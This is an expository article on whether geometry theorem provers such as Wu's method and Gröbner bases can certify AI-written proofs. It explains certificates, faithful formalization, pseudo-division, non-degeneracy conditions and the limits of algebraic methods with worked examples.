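# Can geometry provers such as Wu's method certify AI-written proofs?

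## What would it mean to certify a proof?

A geometry prover is a computer program that works out whether a statement about points, lines and circles is a theorem. The best-known procedure for this is Wu's method, which Wu Wen-tsün introduced in the late 1970s. It turns the figure into polynomial equations and settles the question by algebra. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write proofs too, mostly in ordinary prose. To certify a result is to supply something that lets other people confirm it without trusting its source. Whether a geometry prover can do that for a language model's proof depends on what one wants to confirm.

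The need for such a check has grown quickly because models write long proofs faster than people can read them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal model on 372 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that about 4,000 problems were tried, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted three withdrawn proofs and fourteen that had needed repairs, a rate of repair they consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. The underlying problem is that a person can now prompt a model for an argument they can neither understand nor verify, as a mathematicians' advisory group wrote a week before the release in *Responsible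 Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026).

Mathematicians and computer scientists disagree about how far machine checking helps. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton say they think it misses the point, because a theorem comes to be believed only when people read, criticize and use it, and their attention is finite. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), by 32 mathematicians, recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice.

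### What a proof is

Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, restates the definition that the mathematician David Hilbert gave about a century ago. A proof is a finite list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ. Each statement Aᵢ is either an axiom or follows from two earlier entries, some Aⱼ and the statement "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". The last entry is the theorem. A very small example:

1. 12 is a multiple of 4.
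2. If 12 is a multiple of 4, then 12 is even.
3. 12 is even.

If lines 1 and 2 are axioms or have their own proofs, a program can confirm line 3 by matching it against the second half of line 2. This check doesn't depend on what "even" means.

Nobody publishes proofs in this form, and Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has tried. The definition serves more as a standard for settling disputes. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) gives the example of Edward Nelson, who announced in 2011 that the standard axioms of arithmetic contradict one another. Critics pointed out a subtle flaw in his argument, and Nelson accepted it and withdrew the claim. Day to day, readers rely on a looser test that Klowden and Tao call smell. People with bad ideas tend to write proofs with visible superficial faults, so an expert often grows suspicious long before finding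 the actual mistake. Language models weaken that signal because their training rewards text that looks like a correct proof. Klowden and Tao describe AI-written arguments that seem flawless on the surface but contain blunders as basic as treating every odd number as prime.

### Searching, deciding and checking

A *certificate* is data that lets a simple program, the *checker*, confirm a result without repeating the search that found it. For example, suppose you want to show that 8,633 is composite, meaning that it is a product of two smaller whole numbers. If you try dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on, you have to go as far as 89 to find a divisor. But if you are given the pair 89 and 97, which is a certificate, you only need one multiplication. The checker is the only part you have to trust, because the multiplication confirms the result whether the factors came from a careful calculation, a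 lucky guess or a buggy program.

Trial division is also a *decision procedure*, an algorithm that ends with the right answer, true or false, for every statement in a fixed class. Here the class is all statements of the form "n is composite". The procedure tries each whole number from 2 up to the square root of n, and if none divides n, the statement is false.

Many classes of statement have no decision procedure. As Leech and colleagues recall, mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a whole-number solution. A "yes" can still be certified by giving a solution. For y² = x³ − 2, the pair x = 3, y = 5 works, since both sides equal 25. A program can also search by trying pairs of whole numbers in order. It will eventually find a solution if one exists, but otherwise it will run forever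 without showing that there is none. Searching for proofs works the same way. A program can list every formal proof, shortest first, until it finds one that proves the desired theorem.

A prover or checker is *sound* if everything it accepts is true, and *complete* for a class of statements if it accepts every true statement in that class. A program that answers "composite" for even numbers above 2 and for nothing else is sound but incomplete, because it misses 9. A program that answers "composite" for every number is complete but unsound, because it also accepts primes. A decision procedure is sound and complete, and it always stops. Soundness matters more for certification, because an unsound checker can pass a false theorem, whereas an incomplete one only fails to certify some true ones.

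A *proof assistant*, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), applies this division of labour to whole proofs. It is software in which people or models write formal statements and proofs. The user writes a script of high-level commands, called tactics, from which the software builds a complete low-level proof. A small core program, the *kernel*, then checks that proof, as the Rocq manual explains. Many designers aim for a standard described by Paulson (2022) in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, that the assistant should store the low-level proof in full so that a sceptic can write and run an independent checker. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that a reader can therefore disregard possible bugs in the search. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* makes the same point about a proof assistant whose tactics may search badly or contain errors but cannot create a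 theorem themselves.

A different design, which Paulson traces to Robin Milner's work in the 1970s, keeps no low-level proofs, because they filled the memory of computers at the time. Milner's system performed each logical step and then discarded it, and the programming language ensured that only permitted steps could produce a theorem. This is a sound way to build a prover, but it leaves no certificate, so a sceptic has to trust the kernel that did the original work.

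Before a kernel can check a proof, someone has to translate the mathematics into the formal language. This translation is called *formalization*, and the result is *faithful* if it means the same thing as the original. For example, "12 is even" becomes "there is a whole number k such that 12 = 2k". If the translator let k be a fraction, the formal statement would also hold for 13, and a kernel would accept a proof that 13 is "even".

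### Four things one might certify

A school theorem can illustrate the different ways a proof can go wrong. Let ABC be a triangle with AB = AC, and let M be the midpoint of BC. Then AM is perpendicular to BC. The usual proof uses the triangles ABM and ACM. They are congruent because AB = AC by hypothesis, BM = CM by the choice of M, and they share the side AM. Their angles at M are therefore equal. These angles together make a straight line, so each is 90°.

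The first thing to certify is that the theorem is true, which it is regardless of the proof offered for it. Suppose a language model argues that angles BAM and ABM are both 45°, so the third angle, AMB, is 90°. The arithmetic and the conclusion are correct. But the two angles are 45° only when the original triangle has a right angle at A, so the proof relies on a claim that is false in general.

To catch that error, we have to certify the second thing, that each intermediate claim is true. A *truth check* tests whether a claim follows from the problem's hypotheses, and "BAM is 45°" fails it.

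Now suppose the model gives the usual proof but justifies BM = CM by citing AB = AC. Every claim in this version is true, but the reason is wrong, because BM = CM follows from M being the midpoint of BC, and AB = AC puts no constraint on where M lies along BC. A truth check accepts this step, but an *inference check*, which tests whether a claim follows from the particular facts the proof cites for it, rejects it. This is the third thing one might certify, and it comes closest to what a teacher or referee looks for.

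If every step passes an inference check, the proof starts from the actual hypotheses and no claim depends on itself, then every claim is true, including the theorem. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, attribute the ease of checking formal proofs largely to this structure. Each unit states its premises and conclusion, so a checker can take the units one at a time and treat the earlier ones as settled. Knowing that a theorem is true, however, doesn't establish whether a given argument for it is valid.

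The fourth thing is that the formal statement means the same as the informal one. If the formal version of the midpoint theorem had an extra hypothesis, BC = AB, a kernel would accept a correct proof of it, but the result would cover only isosceles triangles. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that such mismatches are not rare, and *Lean Atlas* (2026) calls AI-written formal proofs "semantic hallucination" when they pass the checker but fail to express the intended mathematics. Careful people make this mistake too. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports a case from Flyspeck, the project that formally proved Kepler's conjecture about the densest packing of equal spheres. One bound allowed a different constant for each packing, but the intended statement needed a single constant for all of them.

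The amount of reading this fourth check requires varies widely. Kallel and El Louadi measured an earlier OpenAI release, from August 2026, in which ten results came with formal proofs in Lean. The proofs filled 20.6 megabytes and the statements only 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1, but the statements introduced 218 definitions of their own, and an expert would have to compare each one with the standard notion. In the October release, the formal statement of a major result on the Riemann zeta function took nine lines and used the zeta function from Lean's shared library. Leech and colleagues observed that this left little room for error. They also found that 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, and that nobody had by then confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

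Kallel and El Louadi go further and argue, following the philosopher James Fetzer, that no program can certify faithfulness even in principle. To compare a formal statement with a question in words, the program would need a formal version of the question too, and someone would then have to ask whether that version is faithful. This argument rules out a proof of faithfulness, but it does not show that comparisons by people or AI systems are unreliable. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* suggests measuring the reliability of such comparisons by rechecking a random sample.

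A geometry prover may deliver the first of these four things but none of the others. Given the midpoint theorem, a prover will output "true" whether the proof being checked is the usual one, the 45° one or the one with the wrong reason, because it doesn't take the proof as input. Even the "true" applies only to the formal version of the problem that somebody typed in.

### Two families of geometry prover

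An *algebraic prover* turns the figure into polynomial equations. For the midpoint theorem, one can put M at the origin, B at (−b, 0), C at (b, 0) and A at (p, q). The hypothesis AB = AC becomes (p + b)² + q² = (p − b)² + q², which simplifies to 4pb = 0. Unless b is zero, which would collapse the triangle, p must be zero, so A is directly above or below M. Wu's method belongs to this family, as do Gröbner bases, another general technique for polynomial systems. A *synthetic prover* applies geometric rules to known facts, adding one fact after another until it reaches the conclusion. A recent example is TongGeometry, built by Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search*. Each line of its proofs states a fact, such as the equality of two angles, and names the earlier facts it follows from, so an inference check can be applied to each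 line.

The synthetic approach is older. According to *Towards Ranking Geometric Automated Theorem Provers* (2019), the first geometry provers, from 1959 onwards, imitated traditional reasoning and wrote readable proofs, but they were slow and handled a narrow range of problems. Algebraic methods are faster and handle a much wider range, but they lose the link between the computation and the geometry. Some later methods, such as the area method, try to keep part of the advantages of both by calculating with geometric quantities instead of coordinates.

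Wu's method does not produce proofs a person can read. *An XML-Format for Conjectures in Geometry (Work-in-Progress)* (2012) describes the output of algebraic methods such as Wu's as a yes-or-no conclusion, and when a program does record its work, the record is a long polynomial calculation. Researchers who build teaching software have rejected algebraic methods for this reason. *Interactive, Intelligent Tutoring for Auxiliary Constructions in Geometry Proofs* (2017) calls such proofs incomprehensible to students, and *Automating the Generation of High School Geometry Proofs using Prolog* (2020) uses synthetic methods because its tutor had to show readable arguments.

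The belief may come from systems that combine the two families. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) combined Wu's method with AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind prover that does write synthetic proofs, and the combination outperformed human gold medallists on a set of 30 olympiad problems. Wu's method alone solved fifteen, including two that no other automatic prover had solved. For those two, it confirmed that the statements were true but did not produce a proof that a contestant could have submitted.

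## How does Wu's method prove a geometry theorem?

Wu's method uses polynomial long division to divide the conclusion of a theorem by each of its hypotheses in turn. If the final remainder is zero, the theorem is true for every figure except possibly some degenerate ones, and the division shows which figures to leave out.

Much of the algebra comes from the American mathematician Joseph Ritt, who developed it in books on differential equations and differential algebra published in 1932 and 1950. His main tool, the characteristic set, replaces a system of equations with one that you can solve for one unknown at a time. Wu, a topologist, came to the subject late. He recalls in *Selected Works of Wen-Tsun Wu* (2008) that he spent part of the Cultural Revolution working alongside labourers at a computer manufacturer, and that the power of the machines led him to think about using them for mathematics.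 He was also reading the history of Chinese mathematics, and his first paper on the method, from 1978, traces its polynomial calculations to Chinese work of the 12th to 14th centuries.

The logician Alfred Tarski had already published a decision procedure for elementary geometry in 1948, and it covered inequalities as well as equations. But Wu noted that computers had so far proved only very trivial geometry theorems, because methods like Tarski's were too complicated to run. He restricted his method to a narrower class of statements that leaves out betweenness, meaning any claim about which of three points on a line lies in the middle. Within that class, a person could use the method to prove quite difficult theorems with pencil and paper.

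Computer programs followed within a few years. In a 1984 paper, reprinted in the *Journal of Automated Reasoning* as *Basic principles of mechanical theorem proving in elementary geometries* (Wu, 1986), Wu used small computers to prove Morley's theorem, about the lines that trisect the angles of a triangle, and a theorem about conics that he had discovered. Shang-Ching Chou, at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote his own programs and collected 512 theorems proved by the method, including nearly all the famous ones. Chou and Ko (1986), in *On Mechanical Theorem Proving in Minkowskian Plane Geometry*, added at least 40 theorems from the geometry of special relativity, where the squared length of a segment is x² − y² instead of x² + y². Only the translation into polynomials changes there, and the division works the same way.

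### From the figure to polynomials

Our example is the theorem that the diagonals of a parallelogram bisect each other. Let ABCD be the parallelogram and let O be the point where AC and BD cross. We will prove that AO = OC. The other half, BO = OD, follows by relabelling the corners.

Start with coordinates. Moving or turning a figure doesn't change any lengths or make parallel lines cross, so you can put A at the origin and B on the horizontal axis:

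A = (0, 0), B = (u₁, 0), C = (u₂, u₃), D = (x₂, x₁), O = (x₄, x₃)

The variables u₁, u₂ and u₃ are free. You can choose them as you like, and each choice gives you three corners. The x variables are dependent, because those three corners determine the fourth corner, D, and the crossing point, O. The x variables are numbered in the order you could work them out, starting with the height of D, which must be the same as that of C, followed by D's horizontal position and then the coordinates of O.

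Each hypothesis now becomes a polynomial that has to equal zero:

- h₁ = u₁x₁ − u₁u₃ (DC is parallel to AB)
- h₂ = u₃x₂ − (u₂ − u₁)x₁ (AD is parallel to BC)
- h₃ = x₁x₄ − (x₂ − u₁)x₃ − u₁x₁ (O lies on BD)
- h₄ = u₃x₄ − u₂x₃ (O lies on AC)

For example, to get from A to D you go x₂ across and x₁ up, and to get from B to C you go u₂ − u₁ across and u₃ up. AD and BC are parallel when x₂u₃ = (u₂ − u₁)x₁, which is h₂ = 0.

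The conclusion AO = OC says that x₄² + x₃² = (u₂ − x₄)² + (u₃ − x₃)². The squares of x₃ and x₄ cancel, leaving

g = 2u₂x₄ + 2u₃x₃ − u₂² − u₃²

The task is to show that g is zero whenever h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄ are.

The four hypotheses match the four dependent variables because the theorem, like most in textbooks, describes a construction, in which each new point brings the equations that fix its own coordinates. Wu observed that these equations rarely have a degree above two. In *On Wu's method for proving constructive geometric theorems*, Wang (1989) calls a theorem constructive when every step gives equations that are linear in the new coordinates, as in the parallelogram.

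### Division when the coefficients are letters

Ordinary long division of polynomials runs into trouble here. Suppose you want to divide x² + 1 by ux − 1. The first term of the quotient would be x/u, which is not a polynomial, and it makes no sense at all if u is zero. The remedy, which *Euclid's Algorithm vs. Euclid's Geometry* describes as a loosening of the rules, is to multiply the dividend by a high enough power of the divisor's leading coefficient before you divide. Here u² is enough:

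u²(x² + 1) = (ux + 1)(ux − 1) + (u² + 1)

The remainder, u² + 1, no longer contains x. This is *pseudo-division*. In general, to divide g by f you pick the last variable that occurs in f and treat everything else as a coefficient. The coefficient of the highest power of that variable is called the *initial* of f. If we write I for the initial, the result has the form

Iˢ·g = q·f + r

where r has a lower degree in the chosen variable than f does. The procedure is a simple loop. You multiply what is left of g by I and subtract the multiple of f that cancels the highest power. The degree falls each time, so the loop ends.

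Now suppose that r is zero, and take any figure for which f = 0. The formula then gives Iˢ·g = 0, so either g is zero, as we wanted, or I is. To conclude that g = 0, we have to assume that I isn't zero, which is where non-degeneracy conditions enter the method.

### Putting the hypotheses in triangular form

With several hypotheses, you divide by each in turn, and each division should get rid of one dependent variable. For that, each polynomial has to introduce exactly one new variable. A system like this is called *triangular*. In the parallelogram, h₁ introduces x₁ and h₂ introduces x₂, but h₃ and h₄ both contain x₄ and nothing introduces x₃ on its own. So we use h₄ to remove x₄ from h₃:

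f₃ = u₃h₃ − x₁h₄ = I·x₃ − u₁u₃x₁, where I = u₂x₁ − u₃x₂ + u₁u₃

This is itself a pseudo-division, of h₃ by h₄. Whenever h₃ and h₄ are both zero, f₃ is zero too, so every figure that satisfied the old hypotheses satisfies the new ones. The system now looks like this:

| Polynomial | New variable | Initial |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ = u₁x₁ − u₁u₃ | x₁ | u₁ |
| h₂ = u₃x₂ − (u₂ − u₁)x₁ | x₂ | u₃ |
| f₃ = I·x₃ − u₁u₃x₁ | x₃ | I |
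| h₄ = u₃x₄ − u₂x₃ | x₄ | u₃ |

You could solve the equations by going down the table and finding one unknown per line, as long as none of the initials is zero.

One replacement was enough here. For more complicated systems, Wu gives a general procedure based on Ritt's. It ranks polynomials by their last variable and then, for ties, by their degree in that variable. From the current list, it picks the lowest-ranking triangular set whose members can't be simplified by dividing them by one another. It divides everything else in the list by this set, adds any non-zero remainders to the list, and starts again. Each new remainder makes a lower-ranking set available. Ranks can't go down forever, so the procedure eventually produces no new remainders and stops.

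The procedure ends with a *characteristic set* of the original system. *Formalizing Wu-Ritt Method in Lean 4* (Xiao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a triangular set whose equations hold at every solution of the original equations, and which leaves remainder zero when you divide any original polynomial by it. The two systems therefore have the same solutions wherever none of the initials is zero. The four polynomials in the table form a characteristic set. Wu found the full procedure laborious and seldom necessary, because the hypotheses of an ordinary theorem are usually triangular already or need only a little hand calculation.

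### Dividing the conclusion

We now divide g by the four polynomials, starting with the last variable and working backwards. We write N for u₂² + u₃² to keep the formulas short.

**Removing x₄.** The initial of h₄ is u₃, so multiply g by u₃ and subtract 2u₂ times h₄:

u₃·g − 2u₂·h₄ = N(2x₃ − u₃)

**Removing x₃.** Multiply this result by I and subtract 2N times f₃:

I·N(2x₃ − u₃) − 2N·f₃ = Nu₃(2u₁x₁ − I) = Nu₃(u₃x₂ + (2u₁ − u₂)x₁ − u₁u₃)

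**Removing x₂.** The coefficient of x₂ is now Nu₃², which is already a multiple of u₃, the initial of h₂. There's no need to multiply by anything. Subtracting Nu₃ times h₂ leaves

Nu₃(u₁x₁ − u₁u₃)

**Removing x₁.** The bracket is h₁, so subtracting Nu₃ times h₁ leaves zero.

The algebra is easy to get wrong, so it helps to check it on an actual parallelogram. With B = (4, 0), C = (6, 2), D = (2, 2) and O = (3, 1), we have u₁ = 4, u₂ = 6, u₃ = 2, x₁ = 2, x₂ = 2, x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 3. Then h₁ = 8 − 8, h₂ = 4 − 4, h₃ = 6 + 2 − 8 and h₄ = 6 − 6, which are all zero, and g = 36 + 4 − 36 − 4 = 0. Both AO and OC have length √10. The initial I is 12 − 4 + 8 = 16, which is nonzero. This check can expose a mistake, but it covers only one figure. The division proves the theorem because it treats u₁, u₂ and u₃ as letters throughout.

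The polynomials stay small in this example, but more often they grow before they reach zero. Wu gives the record of a computer run for Pappus's theorem, which says that three crossing points in a certain figure lie on one line. The conclusion starts with 6 terms. Dividing by the six hypotheses in turn gives polynomials with 8, 12, 16, 18 and 16 terms, and then zero. For harder theorems the intermediate polynomials can reach hundreds or thousands of terms, and Wu's program then broke them into their coefficients and reduced each one separately. Wu regarded such a record as a proof of the theorem. Choosing different coordinates gives a different record and so, in his view, a different proof.

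### Where the non-degeneracy conditions come from

In the parallelogram, we multiplied g only by u₃ and I. The division therefore shows that u₃·I·g is zero for every figure that satisfies the hypotheses, so AO = OC whenever u₃ ≠ 0 and I ≠ 0. Adding up the steps of the division gives an identity that a separate program can check.

The first condition has an obvious meaning, that C doesn't lie on the line through A and B. The meaning of I is harder to see, but the hypotheses simplify it. Since h₂ = 0, we can replace u₃x₂ with (u₂ − u₁)x₁, which turns I into u₁x₁ + u₁u₃. And since h₁ = 0, we can replace u₁x₁ with u₁u₃. This gives

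I = 2u₁u₃

which, apart from its sign, is twice the area of the parallelogram. So I ≠ 0 means that u₁ and u₃ are both non-zero. In other words, A and B are different points, C is off the line that joins them, and the parallelogram isn't flat. Wu's general recipe would list every initial in the table and so also require u₁ ≠ 0, but that already follows from I ≠ 0.

The theorem fails without this condition. Let B = (4, 0), C = (6, 0) and D = (2, 0), so that all four corners lie on the horizontal axis. Both diagonals then lie on the axis, so any point on it counts as their intersection. The point O = (1, 0) satisfies all four hypotheses, but AO = 1 and OC = 5.

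Textbooks rarely mention such conditions. Wu argued in 1982 that this omission is a weakness of traditional proofs. A proof in Euclid's style cites earlier theorems, each with its own unstated exceptions, and a careful author would have to rule them out at every citation. Wu thought this quite impossible even for a moderately complex theorem. In his method, the calculation generates the conditions, so nobody has to think of them beforehand.

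The list of conditions it generates isn't always the shortest possible, though. *Lecture Notes 2*, from a course on polynomial systems at North Carolina State University, applies Wu's method to the same theorem with different labels. B and C are now the neighbours of A, so the fourth corner is at (u₁ + u₂, u₃). The division again ends in zero, under the conditions that u₁, u₃ and u₁ + u₂ are not zero. The condition on u₁ + u₂ excludes every parallelogram whose fourth corner is directly above or below A. Those figures aren't degenerate, and the theorem is true for them. The condition appears only because u₁ + u₂ happens to appear in an initial.

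A zero remainder proves that the conclusion holds wherever the listed conditions do, but leaves the excluded figures undecided. A theorem that holds in all but degenerate cases is called *generically true*. To test an excluded case, Wu advises adding it to the hypotheses as another equation, such as u₁ + u₂ = 0, and running the method again.

### What a non-zero remainder means

A non-zero remainder is harder to interpret, because a true theorem can produce one. For example, let A = (0, 0) and B = (u, 0), with u not zero. If a point P = (x₁, 0) is as far from A as B is, and P is not the mirror image of B at (−u, 0), then P must be B.

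The equal distances give x₁² − u² = 0. The second hypothesis is that two points differ, which means x₁ + u isn't zero. We can write this as an equation by requiring x₁ + u to have a reciprocal, x₂, since zero has none. This gives (x₁ + u)x₂ − 1 = 0. The conclusion is x₁ − u = 0. The hypotheses are already triangular, so we can start dividing. But the conclusion doesn't contain x₂, and its degree in x₁ is lower than that of x₁² − u², so division leaves it unchanged. The remainder is x₁ − u, which isn't the zero polynomial.

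This went wrong because x₁² − u² factors as (x₁ − u)(x₁ + u), so the hypotheses describe two separate cases, which the division treats as one. Splitting them resolves the difficulty. If x₁ = u, the remainder is zero. If x₁ = −u, the second hypothesis becomes −1 = 0, so no such figures exist.

A triangular system is *irreducible* if none of its polynomials factors in this way, even when you take the earlier equations into account. Wu proved that if an irreducible system gives a non-zero remainder, the conclusion doesn't follow from the hypotheses, even with the non-degeneracy conditions added. The parallelogram system is irreducible because each of its polynomials is linear in its new variable.

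His 1978 paper has some examples of such refutations. For a right-angled triangle with hypotenuse c, he asks for which whole numbers n it is true that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and the method confirms only n = 2, which is Pythagoras's theorem. He also tests the claim that the angles of any triangle satisfy

cos 2A + cos 2B + cos 2C + 4 cos A cos B cos C = 0

The remainder is −1, so the left-hand side must equal −1 for every triangle. This refutes the claim and shows how to repair it.

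Systems that split are common in geometry, because one set of equations often describes several figures. Feuerbach's theorem says that a triangle's nine-point circle touches its inscribed circle and its three escribed circles, each of which touches one side from outside and the extensions of the other two. In Wu's treatment, the same equations describe the inscribed and escribed circles, and the system splits into a separate case for each of the four. Handling such systems in full requires factoring the polynomials, dividing the conclusion separately in each case, and doing the same for any new cases. Xiao and colleagues proved in Lean that a related procedure, which splits off the cases where an initial is zero, always ends and loses no solutions.

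Factoring was so slow in the 1980s that Wu considered a complete splitting infeasible in practice. His program therefore divides first and looks for factors only if the remainder is not zero, since a zero remainder already proves the theorem. Division alone is usually enough because people mostly try to prove theorems they already believe. However, it is sound but incomplete, and Wu's method becomes a decision procedure only with the splitting. Even then, "false" means false for complex coordinates, so the statement may still be true in the ordinary plane.

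### Gröbner bases

The other well-known algebraic prover uses Gröbner bases, which Bruno Buchberger introduced in 1965. A Gröbner basis is also a rewritten version of the hypotheses. Dividing a polynomial by it leaves a remainder of zero exactly when the polynomial is a sum of multiples of the hypotheses. To test a theorem, you add the equation y·g = 1, where y is a new variable. This equation can hold only if g is not zero, so adding it assumes that the conclusion is false. You then compute a Gröbner basis to see whether the number 1 is a sum of multiples of the enlarged set of hypotheses. If it is, the assumption leads to a contradiction and the theorem is true. The test is exact for complex coordinates, so a theorem fails if it needs a condition that was left unstated. In *Lecture Notes 2*, the parallelogram theorem fails the test because the equations also allow three families of flat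 figures, and the conclusion is false for some of them.

There are two ways around this. One is to add the missing condition yourself. For example, the parallelogram theorem passes once you add z·u₁u₃ = 1, where z is another new variable. But you have to know what to add, and the slides *Geometric theorem proving* give this as a reason to prefer a method that generates the conditions automatically. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* mentions that Peter Novotný proved 11 of 17 olympiad geometry problems with Gröbner bases, but had to add the non-degeneracy conditions by hand. The other way is to allow division by any non-zero polynomial in the free variables. The test then checks whether the theorem is generically true, and the denominators show which conditions it needs. With this change, the two methods can prove most of the same theorems and differ mainly in speed.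 According to *Lecture Notes 2*, Wu's method is usually more efficient.

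## Which geometry statements can algebra decide?

Wu's method and Gröbner bases apply to the same class of statements. The hypotheses and the conclusion must be polynomial equations in the coordinates of a fixed number of points, with a single equation as the conclusion. The hypotheses may also require certain polynomials to be nonzero. The full version of either method can decide any statement of this form. However, the result applies to figures whose points may have complex coordinates, and it usually excludes degenerate figures.

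Many geometry statements can be written as polynomial equations. Suppose you go p across and q up to get from A to B, and r across and s up to get from C to D. Then AB and CD are parallel when ps − qr = 0, perpendicular when pr + qs = 0, and equally long when p² + q² = r² + s². The tangent of the angle between the two lines is (ps − qr)/(pr + qs), so the claim that two angles are equal becomes a polynomial equation once you multiply out the denominators. Midpoints, circles and tangent lines work similarly. If you give each point a third coordinate, the methods also prove theorems of solid geometry, which *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* points out take much more effort with synthetic methods. *Supporting Proving and Discovering Geometric Inequalities in GeoGebra by using Tarski* (Brown, Kovács and Vajda, 2022) reports that the algebraic prover built into GeoGebra,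 a free program for drawing figures, proves hundreds of well-known theorems, all about equalities.

### Why complex coordinates matter

Points in the ordinary plane have real coordinates, but an algebraic prover also allows complex ones, which involve the number i, whose square is −1. Consider the statement "if the squared distance from A to B is zero, then A = B". With A at (0, 0) and B at (x, y), the hypothesis is x² + y² = 0. Squares of real numbers are never negative, so if x and y are real, both must be zero and the statement is true. The statement is false over the complex numbers, because the point B = (1, i) satisfies the hypothesis (1² + i² = 1 − 1 = 0) but is different from A.

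The same thing can happen with a theorem that somebody might really want to prove. If the sides of a triangle satisfy a² + b² + c² = ab + bc + ca, then the triangle is equilateral. To see why, move everything to the left and double it, which gives

(a − b)² + (b − c)² + (c − a)² = 0

For real numbers, this forces a = b = c. But if a, b and c are the three complex cube roots of 1, both sides of the original equation are zero even though the numbers are different. An algebraic prover therefore rejects a theorem that is true for real numbers.

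Errors of this kind affect only verdicts of "false". Every real figure is also a complex figure, so a conclusion that holds for all nondegenerate complex figures also holds for the real ones among them. A verdict of "false" needs to be confirmed by a counterexample with real coordinates.

Provers work over the complex numbers despite this because the algebra is simpler there. The Gröbner basis test checks whether 1 can be written as a sum of multiples of the given polynomials, and a theorem of Hilbert's guarantees that it can whenever the system has no complex solutions. This guarantee does not hold for real solutions. For example, x² + 1 = 0 has no real solutions, but no polynomial multiple of x² + 1 equals 1. In practice, the equations nearly always have rational coefficients, and only the solutions range over the complex numbers. *Detecting truth, just on parts* (Kovács, Recio and Vélez,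 2018) uses this combination because the algorithms perform better with it.

### Between, inside and longer than

Many geometric statements involve order, which equations can't express. Suppose A is at 0 and B is at 1 on a number line, and P is at t. P lies between A and B when 0 < t < 1. A polynomial in t that is zero for all of these values has infinitely many roots, so it must be zero for every t. Any polynomial equation in t that holds all along the segment therefore holds on the rest of the line.

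Adding an extra unknown gets around this over the real numbers, but not over the complex numbers. For real t, the equation t(1 − t) = s² has a real solution s exactly when 0 ≤ t ≤ 1, because a real square can't be negative. But every complex number has a square root, so over the complex numbers the equation has a solution s for every t.

"Inside" and "longer than" run into the same obstacle. A point is inside a triangle if it's on the correct side of three lines, and each condition is an inequality. Brown and colleagues list other cases from school geometry. The equations for an angle's bisector also describe the external bisector, and in Feuerbach's theorem the inscribed and escribed circles share their equations. The equations for a regular polygon can also describe a star. For example, constructing a regular pentagon requires c = cos 72°, which satisfies 4c² + 2c − 1 = 0, but the other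 root is cos 144°, which produces a five-pointed star.

Even a length causes trouble, because only its square is a polynomial in the coordinates. If d² = 25, then d could be 5 or −5. A prover that works with equations therefore can't test directly whether three lengths satisfy a + b = c. The usual substitute is

(a + b − c)(b + c − a)(c + a − b)(a + b + c) = 0

This allows for every choice of sign, but it is a weaker claim because it also holds when b + c = a, for example.

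### True on parts, false on parts

Choosing between two intersection points is another problem of this kind, and it can make the verdict depend on how someone describes the figure. Thales' theorem is an example: if AB is a diameter of a circle and C is another point on the circle, then AC is perpendicular to BC.

One way to construct the figure is to choose A and B first, take their midpoint O, draw the circle around O through A, and choose C on it. With A = (−1, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (x, y), the only hypothesis is x² + y² = 1. The conclusion is (x + 1)(x − 1) + y² = 0, which is the same equation rearranged, so the theorem is true.

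You could also start with O and A, draw the circle, choose C on it, and let B be the point where the line OA meets the circle. Now B = (b, 0) with b² = 1. This equation has two solutions, because the line meets the circle twice. The solution b = 1 is the one you want, and b = −1 puts B back at A. The left side of the conclusion is now (x + 1)(x − b) + y². Replacing y² with 1 − x² turns it into

(1 − b)(x + 1)

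If b = 1, this is zero and the theorem holds for that family of figures. If b = −1, it is 2(x + 1), which is zero only when C is also at A, so the theorem generally fails for that family.

The second family, in which B coincides with A, is non-degenerate by the provers' definition. The solutions of a system of equations fall into families called components, and a component is degenerate if the free variables have to satisfy an extra equation on it. When B coincides with A, C can still be anywhere on the circle, so the free variables satisfy no extra equation. Kovács, Recio and Vélez call a statement *generally true* if it holds on every non-degenerate component and *generally false* if it fails on every one. If it holds on some and fails on others, they call it *true on parts, false on parts*.

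They also found a way to detect such statements without the often slow step of computing the components. First you assume the conclusion is false and eliminate the dependent variables from the system. If this leaves an equation between the free variables, the counterexamples occur only in special positions, and the statement is generally true. Otherwise you start again, this time assuming the conclusion is true. If this leaves an equation, the conclusion holds only in special positions, and the statement is generally false. If neither elimination leaves an equation, the statement is true on parts, as in the second construction of Thales' theorem, where every position of C allows both b = 1 and b = −1.

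The remedy in this case is to add the hypothesis that A and B are different points. Sometimes it is less obvious which figure the user meant. Kovács and colleagues draw two circles of radius √3 around A = (0, 0) and B = (2, 0), which meet at (1, √2) and (1, −√2). Let E and F each be a point where the circles meet. AE is parallel to BF if E and F are different points, but not if they are the same point. The equations for E and F are identical, so they allow both cases. Writing √2 into the coordinates would distinguish the cases, but Kovács and colleagues think the expressions get too complicated for this to be realistic in general.

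The verdict also depends on which variables you treat as free. Kovács and colleagues give the example of the hypothesis xy = 0, which describes the two coordinate axes, and the conclusion y = 0. If x is free, the vertical axis counts as degenerate because x is always zero there, so the statement is generally true. If y is free, the horizontal axis is degenerate instead, and the statement is generally false. In most geometry problems, the free points of the construction determine which variables are free, but there are exceptions.

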